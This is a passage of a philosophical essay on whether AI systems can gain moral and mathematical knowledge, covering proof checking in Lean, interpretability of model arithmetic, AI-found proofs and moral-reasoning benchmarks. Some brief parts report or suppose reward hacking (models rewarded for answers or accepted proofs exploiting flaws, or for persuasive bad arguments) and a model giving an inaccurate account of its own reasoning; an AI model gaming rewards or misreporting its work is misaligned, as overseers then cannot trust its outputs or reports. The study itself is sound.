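A belief is safe if it could not *easily* have been false, so it matters how easily bad data could have got in. A model would have learned an invalid rule instead of modus ponens only if a very large part of human writing had contained the same fallacy. That possibility is remote, so the model's belief in the valid rule looks safe. Tay's beliefs were not safe, because any group of determined users could change them in an afternoon. Moral beliefs that nearly every writer shares are safe for the same reason as the belief in modus ponens, but contested ones may not be.

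The safety of a model's belief also depends on how safe its teachers' beliefs were. Suppose a society came to reject slavery only because of a war it nearly lost. Its members would be right about slavery, but they could easily have been wrong, and so could a model that learned from them or a child born there.

A child whose parents teach her that cruelty is fine may still feel sorry for the animals they hurt, and her sympathy is evidence that doesn't depend on what her parents say. A model that learned only from those parents would have no such evidence. But a model that learns from millions of writers has far more teachers than any child, which gives it some protection against their mistakes if those mistakes are partly independent.

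Olson suggests a test based on the distinction between moral rules and conventions. Railton's schoolchildren made this distinction when they obeyed the teacher about raising their hands but not about jabbing a neighbour. Developers would first train a system on correct labels, then on a second set with the labels reversed, so that hitting people with a bat, for example, might be labelled as something people should do. A good system would change its judgments about the conventions but not about the hitting. Olson argues that to pass, a system needs a foundation of moral principles that data can't overturn.

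Olson admits that somebody would have to choose which principles to build in. They might choose badly, so the system's beliefs would depend on luck at an earlier stage. Another weakness is that the test measures how firmly a system holds the beliefs it started with. Suppose developers in a slave-owning society had built in the principle that masters own their slaves. Their system would keep this principle despite every argument and new label, and would pass the test by its developers' standards.

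### A learner in the 1700s

By contrast, the AI that Steiner imagined sending back to the 1700s could become an abolitionist only by giving up something most of its teachers believed.

Suppose developers at the time train a learner on 10,000 short stories, each labelled acceptable or wrong. In 9,500 of them the people are free, and the labels condemn kidnapping, beating people to make them work, and selling children away from their parents. The other 500 describe the same acts done to enslaved people, and the labels call them acceptable. There are two obvious rules that the learner could adopt:

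| Rule | Labels it fits |
|---|---|
| These acts are wrong | 9,500 |
| These acts are wrong unless the victim is a slave | 10,000 |

The second rule is only a few words longer and fits 500 more labels, so a learner that aims to predict the labels will choose it. If the developers had left out the stories about slavery, the learner would probably have adopted the first rule, and would then have condemned slavery when someone described it. In this case, more evidence about what people think makes the learner less likely to be right. A student also copies this sort of bias easily, because it follows a simple pattern.

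To become an abolitionist, the learner has to treat the exception as a mistake. This requires learning some facts, such as that enslaved people suffer as much as anyone else and love their children as much, which many slaveholders denied. The learner also has to learn how people criticise moral judgments. Many people in the 1700s would have agreed that a judge shouldn't decide a case in which he has money at stake, and that anyone who treats two people differently should give them a reason. If the learner applied these standards to slavery, it would notice that the people defending the exception often profited from it, and that their reasons relied on false claims about the people they enslaved.

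It would then have to give these standards more weight than 500 labels. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The labels don't supply it, since the developers' contemporaries mostly didn't apply their standards in this way. But a few of them did, without any special access to the future. So Steiner is probably right that a system could do the same, if it had learned to criticise judgments and its training didn't penalise disagreeing with the majority.

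But the same habits of criticism could mislead a learner. Locking up a convicted thief looks a lot like kidnapping, and surgery looks a lot like stabbing. A learner that removed every exception to its rules would release all prisoners and ban surgery. It has to judge which differences between cases matter, and people disagree about that even when nobody has the facts wrong. Some people think eating animals is an exception that future generations will condemn, and others think the difference between animals and people justifies it.

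The developers could have improved the learner's chances much more simply by asking enslaved people to label the stories too. Suppose that on questions about slavery, 101 free judges are each right 30 per cent of the time, and 100 enslaved judges are each right 90 per cent of the time. On average about 120 of the 201 will be right, and if their mistakes are otherwise independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A learner that only predicted the majority's answers would label slavery as wrong. This remedy isn't available for animals or people not yet born, because they can't label anything.

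## How AI systems learn mathematics, and what proof checking adds

Mathematicians share mistakes too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed. A model trained in 1885 to predict what mathematicians said would have learned to call the proof sound. But once Heawood had his map, anyone could check that the method failed on it, however many experts had believed Kempe. Developers can build checks like this into training, so a model can learn mathematics partly from their results and not only from people's opinions.

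### From text to checked proofs

A model first learns mathematics by predicting text, including textbooks, research papers and homework forums. Most of this text is correct, and most of its mistakes are scattered, but some are common. For example, many people insist that 0.999… (with the nines repeating forever) is slightly less than 1, though the two are equal. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to their sentences, as it does for the rest of the text.

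In the next stage, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes, say, 16 solutions to the same problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and then calculates how well each one did compared with the others:

*(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards*

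If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the right ones. DeepSeek trained one model this way without first having it imitate worked solutions. Its score on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

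People still choose the problems and usually provide the answers. But as long as the answer key is correct, a model that gives 704 instead of 714 for 42 × 17 loses reward, even if most people would have made the same mistake.

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, though. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the answer is 1/3. A program that checks only final answers would reward the student's method for 16/64. Such rewards can produce models like the Llama models described earlier, which got better scores without reasoning that supported their answers.

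A proof checker such as Lean removes this problem. The model writes its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by a permitted rule. The kernel would reject a proof that crosses out the sixes, because no rule permits that step.

In 2022, OpenAI described how a language model could learn from such a checker. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, because its opponent is always about as good as it is, but a system that proves theorems has no opponent. The researchers instead gave the system a collection of statements without proofs, some easy and some hard. It proved easier ones, learned from those proofs, and went on to harder ones.

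| Stage | What comes from people | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The whole training target | Nothing directly, though many writers had calculated or proved what they wrote |
| Rewards for right answers | The problems, and usually the answer key | The model's solutions |
| Proof checking | The axioms, the definitions and the statement to prove | The proof, and the verdict on each step |

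### Shortcuts and methods

A model could get many sums right without having learned to add. It might have memorised the answers, or learned methods that work only on the kinds of sums people write down. Researchers can sometimes find out whether it adds by looking inside the network, as the engineer in the quus example opened the calculator to see whether it had a part that compared numbers with 57.

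In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it got nearly all of the others right too.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. An ordinary clock shows how this works, with 12 positions instead of 113. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each hour turns the hand through 30°, so 9 and 5 are angles of 270° and 150°. A standard formula gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones:

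*cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y*

There is a matching formula for the sine. With these formulas, the network can give every possible answer *c* a score of cos(30° × (9 + 5 − *c*)). The right answer, 2, scores 1, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. But 3, which is next to 2, scores 0.87. To separate 2 from 3 more clearly, we can add a second clock whose hand turns 150° for each hour. On that clock 2 scores 1 again, but 3 scores −0.87, so their totals are 2 and 0. Nanda and colleagues' network used about five such clocks. When the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that relied on them, the network could no longer do the sums.

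The network learned to use angles and trigonometry without being programmed to, and its general method gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data. So training on examples can lead a network to the rule behind them, at least when the network is small, the rule is exact and training goes on for long enough.

Language models have much else to learn, and their arithmetic seems messier. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which goes round like a clock and rises as the number gets larger. They also found that the models add two numbers partly by combining their angles.

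Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues give a less flattering explanation in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They think the several models they studied get most of their accuracy in arithmetic from a "bag of heuristics". They found individual neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180. One pattern alone doesn't determine the answer, but many together usually do. For 226 − 68, one group of neurons might favour answers from 150 to 180, another might favour answers that end in 8, and a third might favour answers below 165. The only answer that fits all three patterns is 158, which is correct.

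The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 is in effect reading a clock with ten positions. The heuristics are also about numbers, not just which words tend to come next, so the models have learned some arithmetic. But rough heuristics can fail on unusual sums that a proper method would get right.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, describes a mixture of this kind in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which is the standard school method. It had apparently learned to add from doing sums in its training text, and to explain addition from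 people's explanations. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to whether it has learned a method, and this is presumably true of its moral reasoning too.

These models are older and weaker than the best systems of 2026, which can write out long calculations or run a program to do them. The newer systems' research results are better evidence of how far AI systems can get in mathematics.

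### Results that nobody had reached

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. It implies that if such a map always gives different outputs for different inputs close to any given input, then it gives different outputs for different inputs everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result the same day with Isabelle, a different proof checker from Lean. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

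The counterexample is short enough to print. It turns any three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input. A slightly longer calculation shows that inputs close together never give the same output. Anyone who knows some calculus can do both calculations.

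The mathematician Terence Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found this example by brute force. More than a thousand unwanted terms have to cancel out, but a map of this kind has far fewer coefficients to adjust, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

Mathematicians have since worked out much of why it works. The expression *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 is the product of *x* − 1, *x* − 2 and *x* − 3. We can write it as one of these factors times a quadratic in three ways, so a map that multiplies the two parts together sends three inputs to the same output. But if we change the parts only slightly, we can still tell which root came from the single factor, so nearby inputs have different outputs. The hard part is fitting this idea into ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao doesn't yet have a fully satisfying geometric explanation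 for why this is possible.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports asking Claude, at about the time of the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude answered that the question rested on a mistake, since nobody had found a counterexample. People had written that for decades, but a counterexample had now been found. A system that only repeated what people had written could not have found it.

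Earlier, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and human mathematicians substantially improved the counterexample within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. A model that answered as people would, which Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, would have said that Erdős was right.

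AI got further ahead of human understanding with the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than a standard approximate method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a version checked in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that it seemed nobody had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs released with it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost impossible to read without an AI's help, but could see that it relied on a strange new construction.

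These systems started from human concepts and questions, and learned a lot of known mathematics from human writing. But the results they found were not in that writing, and this holds whether a platonist or a fictionalist is right about what kind of truth those results have.

### Whether to take a machine's word for it

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey ask what a priori knowledge people can gain from such a machine. A priori knowledge rests on reasoning alone, not on observation or experiment, and mathematical knowledge is the usual example. If we believe a theorem because a reliable machine printed it, we might seem to know it only through observation, as we know the temperature from a thermometer.

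Philosophers first discussed relying on computers in proofs after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1977. They reduced it to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, which took over a month and could not be done by hand. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem therefore depended on carefully written programs being reliable, which we can learn only from experience.

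Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember that she proved a certain step yesterday. She relies on her memory, but her proof contains no premise about how good it is. She infers the next step from yesterday's reasoning and doesn't have to test her memory first, though she would have to think again if she found a reason to distrust it. Appel and Haken's program did exactly what they would have done, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, and they think Appel and Haken relied on its reasoning as the mathematician relies on her own past reasoning.

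A neural network isn't transparent in this way. Suppose a network trained to sort cases like Appel and Haken's makes no mistakes on a long series of tests, then classifies all 1,834 cases as fine. Its record of past success would give us good inductive support for the theorem. But nobody could say what reasoning the network had done, so we couldn't treat its work as reasoning done on our behalf. Burge had made the same point about a human genius whose explanations no one can follow.

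Suppose that a network also writes out a proof, perhaps far too long for anyone to read, and that a transparent program checks every step. Duede and Davey argue that we can then know the theorem a priori. We rely on the checker, which does what a careful person would do with enough time, so it doesn't matter how the network found the proof.

The later history of the four-colour theorem supports them. Appel and Haken's proof also had a long part for people to check by hand. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof in 1997, they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified that part in full. So the manual part was arguably no more secure than the computer part. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, another proof checker, which checked every step.

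In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had formal versions. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that none of the three had a Lean proof.

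Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very good record for a single day, and people had reason to believe most of the unchecked results. But nothing distinguished those three from the rest before someone noticed the error, so anyone who believed one of them based only on the model's output could easily have been wrong. For the results with Lean proofs, a sign error would have made the proof fail.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, is a more extreme example. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Since then, people have cut the code to about 300,000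 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and some leading mathematicians have begun to understand the proof. On Duede and Davey's view, someone who ran the checker in November and understood how it worked could already know a priori that the hypothesis was true.

One might object that people's trust in Lean looks rather empirical. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran more than one checker on the Riemann proof. This resembles comparing several thermometers. Duede and Davey would answer that such tests show only that the machine carries out our reasoning correctly, and that the proof is still what justifies the theorem. That seems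 right for someone who understands the kernel. But most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have never read a line of the kernel, and they rely on the word of others, as most of us do for the fact that lithium is the third element.

Duede and Davey don't count that sort of belief as mathematical knowledge when the source is an opaque genius or network, even a very reliable one. Their standard is stricter than the one Steiner's lithium example relies on. Whether a belief tracks the truth depends more on how easily it could have been false. A false theorem could get past several separately written kernels only if all of them had bugs that let it through. An AI system that checks its proof in Lean has much the same grounds for its conclusion as a mathematician who does so.

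### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms are true. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, notes that a set of proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 used only Lean's three standard axioms. People chose these axioms, and a program can apply them consistently without settling experts' disputes about axioms.

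People also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Other mistakes come from a system's conventions. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, since there are no negative natural numbers. So *a* − *b* + *b* = *a*, which looks obvious, is false when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5.

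A bad statement can also be too easy to prove. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2. A model rewarded for every proof Lean accepts could learn to look for faults like this in the statements people give it, and its proofs would all be valid.

Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. The results in the August release came to 249 pages, but OpenAI also listed the twelve formal statements that a reader would have to compare with the claims in English. This comparison still requires judgment, because no program can check whether a formal definition, such as that of a surface, matches what mathematicians mean by the word.

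Experts can accept every step of a proof and still disagree about whether it solves the intended problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Proving this is part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The physicists who assessed the proof affirmed it. But Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argued that it established a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes certain further properties. A proof checker like Lean can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the problem was meant to require.

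A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Lean would accept proofs of millions of dull facts about sums as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a letter about the proof, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the ideas to combine and guiding Claude to a promising setting before Claude went far ahead.

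### Looking for a checker in ethics

Suppose a model concludes that people in rich countries do wrong whenever they buy luxuries while strangers are starving, and that most people's view of the matter is mistaken. With the Jacobian conjecture, doubters could put three sets of numbers into a formula. Here they would have nothing to calculate, so they would ask the model for an argument, and it might give one like Peter Singer's from 1972:

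1. If someone can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, she ought to do so.
2. Starvation is very bad.
3. By giving up luxuries, people in rich countries can prevent some of it without giving up anything of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give up those luxuries.

Singer's argument would be easy to put into Lean, which would confirm that the conclusion follows. But this only shows that nobody can consistently accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the same proof as a reason to reject the first claim. Mathematicians sometimes do this too, but they agree about enough axioms that they usually accept what has been proved. Singer's first claim, however, is about as controversial as his conclusion.

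A program could also look for inconsistencies in a model's verdicts. It might change the names in a story, or swap who made a promise and who received it, and check whether the verdict changes for no stated reason. This would catch some mistakes, but not the rule that kidnapping and beating people are wrong unless the victim is a slave, because someone could apply that rule consistently.

Observation can check some of the rest. The third claim depends partly on whether donations reach starving people, which researchers can find out. Observation could also disprove the slaveholders' claim that the people they enslaved hardly suffered. If Boyd is right that goodness is a cluster of human needs that support one another, experience could check much more, since a society could try a policy and see whether people's lives improved. But these experiments take decades, and someone who rejects Boyd's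 theory wouldn't accept the results as a test of what is good.

Constructivists, who hold that moral truths are whatever our commitments require, could make more use of a proof checker such as Lean. On their view, most of the task is working out what follows from those commitments, and Lean is good at checking that. Writing people's commitments down formally would be difficult, because they are vague and conflict with one another. A formal version would have to settle many questions that people have left open. A mistake in it would be like a faulty formal statement of a theorem, except that people would agree less about what the statement was supposed to mean.

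Perhaps people could do the checking. A good moral argument, like a good proof, can be easier to recognise than to think of. A man who has never noticed that he condemns his brother for something he does himself may see it at once when a friend points it out. So an AI system could propose arguments that nobody had thought of, and people could judge them. This is probably the closest thing ethics has to the way mathematicians work with AI. But people sometimes accept bad arguments because they are flattering or well written, whereas the way a proof is presented doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts it. A system rewarded whenever people accept its arguments would learn to write those bad arguments too.

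Developers could replace the human judges with a second AI model that grades moral arguments. This would be cheaper, but the second model would also have learned from people what a good argument is, so it might share the first model's mistakes. Lean's kernel is useful partly because it is a different kind of program from the models whose proofs it checks, and it wasn't trained on examples of proofs that people liked.

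Parts of mathematics lack a checker for the same reason. Suppose developers wanted to train a model to say whether a disputed axiom of set theory is true. Lean would accept proofs that assumed the axiom and, separately, proofs that assumed its negation, so the developers couldn't use it to reward the right answer. They would have to go back to asking mathematicians what they think, and the model would learn about the axiom the way models now learn about promises or cruelty.

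## What tests of language models show about moral knowledge

Ethics has no proof checker like Lean, so researchers usually test a model's moral judgment by comparing its answers with people's. The first large tests consisted almost entirely of such comparisons.

### Predicting people's verdicts

In 2020 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset with their paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The dataset contains more than 130,000 short examples that people wrote and labelled. In one part, a narrator describes doing something clearly acceptable or clearly wrong. Another part covers duties and excuses. For example, rain is a good excuse for not painting the house today, but the fact that the old paint has peeled off is not.

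Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on some of the examples and tested them on others. RoBERTa-large agreed with the labels on about 90 per cent of the everyday stories. The researchers also selected a harder set of examples that models tended to get wrong, and on these it agreed about 63 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. The examples about duties came in groups of four similar ones, and a model got credit only if it got all four right. RoBERTa-large did so for about 60 per cent of the ordinary groups and 31 per cent of the harder ones.

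Scoring by groups helps to show whether a model responds to small differences that matter. Gardner and colleagues proposed a similar method, the contrast set, in 2020. A researcher changes a few words of a test example so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes too. On ten datasets, including ones on film reviews and reading comprehension, models scored up to 25 percentage points lower on the changed examples. In 2022, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reported that a language model with the right prompt beat people on part of ETHICS, but that slight changes to the stories could reverse its moral judgments.

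In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. People who checked a sample of its answers accepted about 92 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model with no special training for the task. But users of the public demonstration soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy.

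Talat, Blix and colleagues replied the same year in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi in effect averages the opinions of the people who supplied its data, and that an average opinion isn't necessarily correct. A survey might show that most people in a town disapprove of divorce, but Delphi would turn the same data into the verdict "It's wrong". This is a good objection to treating Delphi's score as a measure of moral accuracy, but it doesn't show that Delphi's verdicts were mostly false, since a majority is often more reliable than its individual members when they don't share the same mistakes.

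### The facsimile problem

A model's verdicts could also be right for bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) starts from this possibility. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The facsimile problem is that a model might produce appropriate answers by imitating moral reasoning in its training text, without doing anything that corresponds to that reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a small example of this when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the 1 but had used another method.

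Some people mean more than this by moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. The narrower sense that Haas and colleagues use is more useful here because, as Boyd allowed, a system could know the moral facts and still not care.

Sounding right is not enough to show moral knowledge. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a moral choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. In particularly hard cases, they preferred the models' justifications.

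Joshua May, who reviewed Nichols's account of moral learning, co-wrote the roadmap. UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, describes the roadmap's proposed tests. Models' training data includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so researchers should write new cases in which the familiar answer would be wrong. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and daughter-in-law. A model that matched the story to the nearest familiar one might condemn it as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

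The other tests vary a single case. Researchers would reword it, or ask for a short written answer instead of a multiple-choice one, to see whether the model's verdict stays the same. They would also change details of the case. A competent model's verdict should take into account whether a man lied to his wife to hide an affair or to keep her birthday party a surprise, but not whether he lied on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues add that the right response may differ between cultures because customs do, and that no test can remove this difficulty.

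These tests have an advantage over ETHICS and Delphi, because researchers can often agree that a detail is irrelevant even when they disagree about the verdict. But someone still has to decide which details matter, and a slaveholder would have counted the fact that the victim is a slave as relevant.

### Rewording and irrelevant detail

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave language models moral questions preceded by short passages about, for example, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. The idea comes from experiments on people, some of which suggest that smelling cinnamon rolls makes them more helpful and hearing a lawnmower makes them less helpful. Unpleasant passages mostly made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, even in easy cases such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim.

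Unpleasant passages had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose score fell by more than 30 percentage points. But pleasant and neutral passages also lowered its score. Across all the models, unpleasant passages lowered scores by at most about ten points more than neutral ones, so much of the fall seems to have come from adding any extra text. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the models, showed some effect on the easy cases but no significant effect on two other sets of questions, in which models judged other people's behaviour. So this weakness may largely disappear as models improve.

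A second study suggests that it doesn't disappear so easily. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, make decisions as automated agents. In one scenario, a confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the agent must decide whether to recommend it again. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times.

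The models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little, and 2 per cent when it would have taken half of the customer's monthly pension. The verdict wavered much as the stakes rose in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. But the wording also had large effects. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording of at least one scenario shifted how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest shift was 99 points, again for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

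Even if both answers to these dilemmas are defensible, a difference of 99 points between wordings suggests that the model was not simply undecided. We would expect an undecided model to choose each option about half the time under every wording, but this one almost always acted one way under one wording and almost never did under another. If there is a right answer, the model got it right under at most one of the two wordings, and it might easily have been given the other. Even its right verdict could therefore easily have been wrong, which makes it unsafe in the sense that matters for knowledge.

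Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of system that anyone can meaningfully align with human values. Three scripted scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and four of the models had nearly perfect stability scores on one of them, about a chemical leak. Stability isn't always a strength either, since several models earned those scores by giving the same answer however serious the leak became.

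### Noticing what matters

The wording of a test question usually reveals which details are morally important. A writer describing a theft from a shop mentions that a customer slipped a watch into her bag, leaves out the weather and the colour of the carpet, and may use the word "steal". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios of this kind.

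Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this makes models look better than they are. For 12 published scenarios, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions such as which features mattered morally and how much. Other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told to look for a particular verdict, and the researchers turned their choices into scores with the formula that reward models use. GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human answers on picking out the important features, so it would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with them. No model did significantly worse than people on any question.

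For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded words and buried the important features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at finding those features, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 41 per cent of comparisons with the human answers, down from about 53 per cent.

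This test matters to the debate about shapelessness because it puts models closer than most tests do to the position of the outsider who has to recognise cruelty without help from evaluative words. But the models had read such words throughout their training. The researchers also compared the models' answers with the best of several human answers to each story, so a model could lose the comparison while doing better than most people.

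Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Either they are no better at noticing what matters in everyday stories, or the people who compared the answers couldn't tell that the philosophers' answers were better. If those people couldn't tell, the models' scores are doubtful too.

### Giving reasons

Other researchers test whether models can explain what makes an act right or wrong. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests neglect this skill. They distinguish predicting how a given population would answer a moral question from applying a moral theory, which requires picking out the features of a case that matter to the theory and deriving a verdict. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might correctly predict that nearly everyone in a country would condemn eating pork without being able to derive that verdict from any principle,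 or it might correctly derive a utilitarian verdict that hardly anyone accepts.

Even the second task isn't the same as finding out what is right, because a valid derivation from a false theory can lead to a false verdict. Low scores on it also may not reflect poor reasoning. RIET Lab had twelve leading models apply moral principles to cases, and its follow-up experiments suggested that much of what looked like poor reasoning came from the required output format and the task's framing.

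For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of moral reasoning so far, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. The test does not set a correct verdict for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the answer considers how a decision would affect patients, or that it avoids recommending something illegal. Another AI model checked which criteria each answer met.

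The models met about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against one another. In a case about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini noted that relying on a tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their results in the next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed this. Models' scores on mathematics barely predicted their scores here. Chiu and colleagues were grading the models' working notes, but for the closed models they mostly had only summaries, which may have left out points in the full notes.

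A score of 48 per cent is also better than it sounds. Experts tried to write high-quality answers to 30 of the cases, and those answers averaged only 53 to 55 per cent of a perfect score.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrates models, because an open-ended answer rarely mentions everything its writer has noticed. They asked models to write the list of criteria themselves, as the experts had done. On 100 of the cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the experts' lists, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70 per cent.

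Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria must not be tied to one line of argument. After they had AI models rewrite these criteria, the average score rose from 71 to 89 per cent. This is good evidence that models know much more about what matters in a dilemma than the original scores suggested. But with the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89 per cent, about a point less than GPT-5.4. Either small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones, or the revised test is too easy to show the difference.

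The second explanation seems more likely, because Llama 3.2 3B also did well. Its lists captured 81 per cent of the experts' considerations, even though irrelevant passages had pushed this small model more than 30 points away from the right action in easy cases. So a model can list what matters and still give a verdict that depends on something else. Generic entries such as honesty, autonomy and harm to others probably help a list cover much of almost any dilemma.

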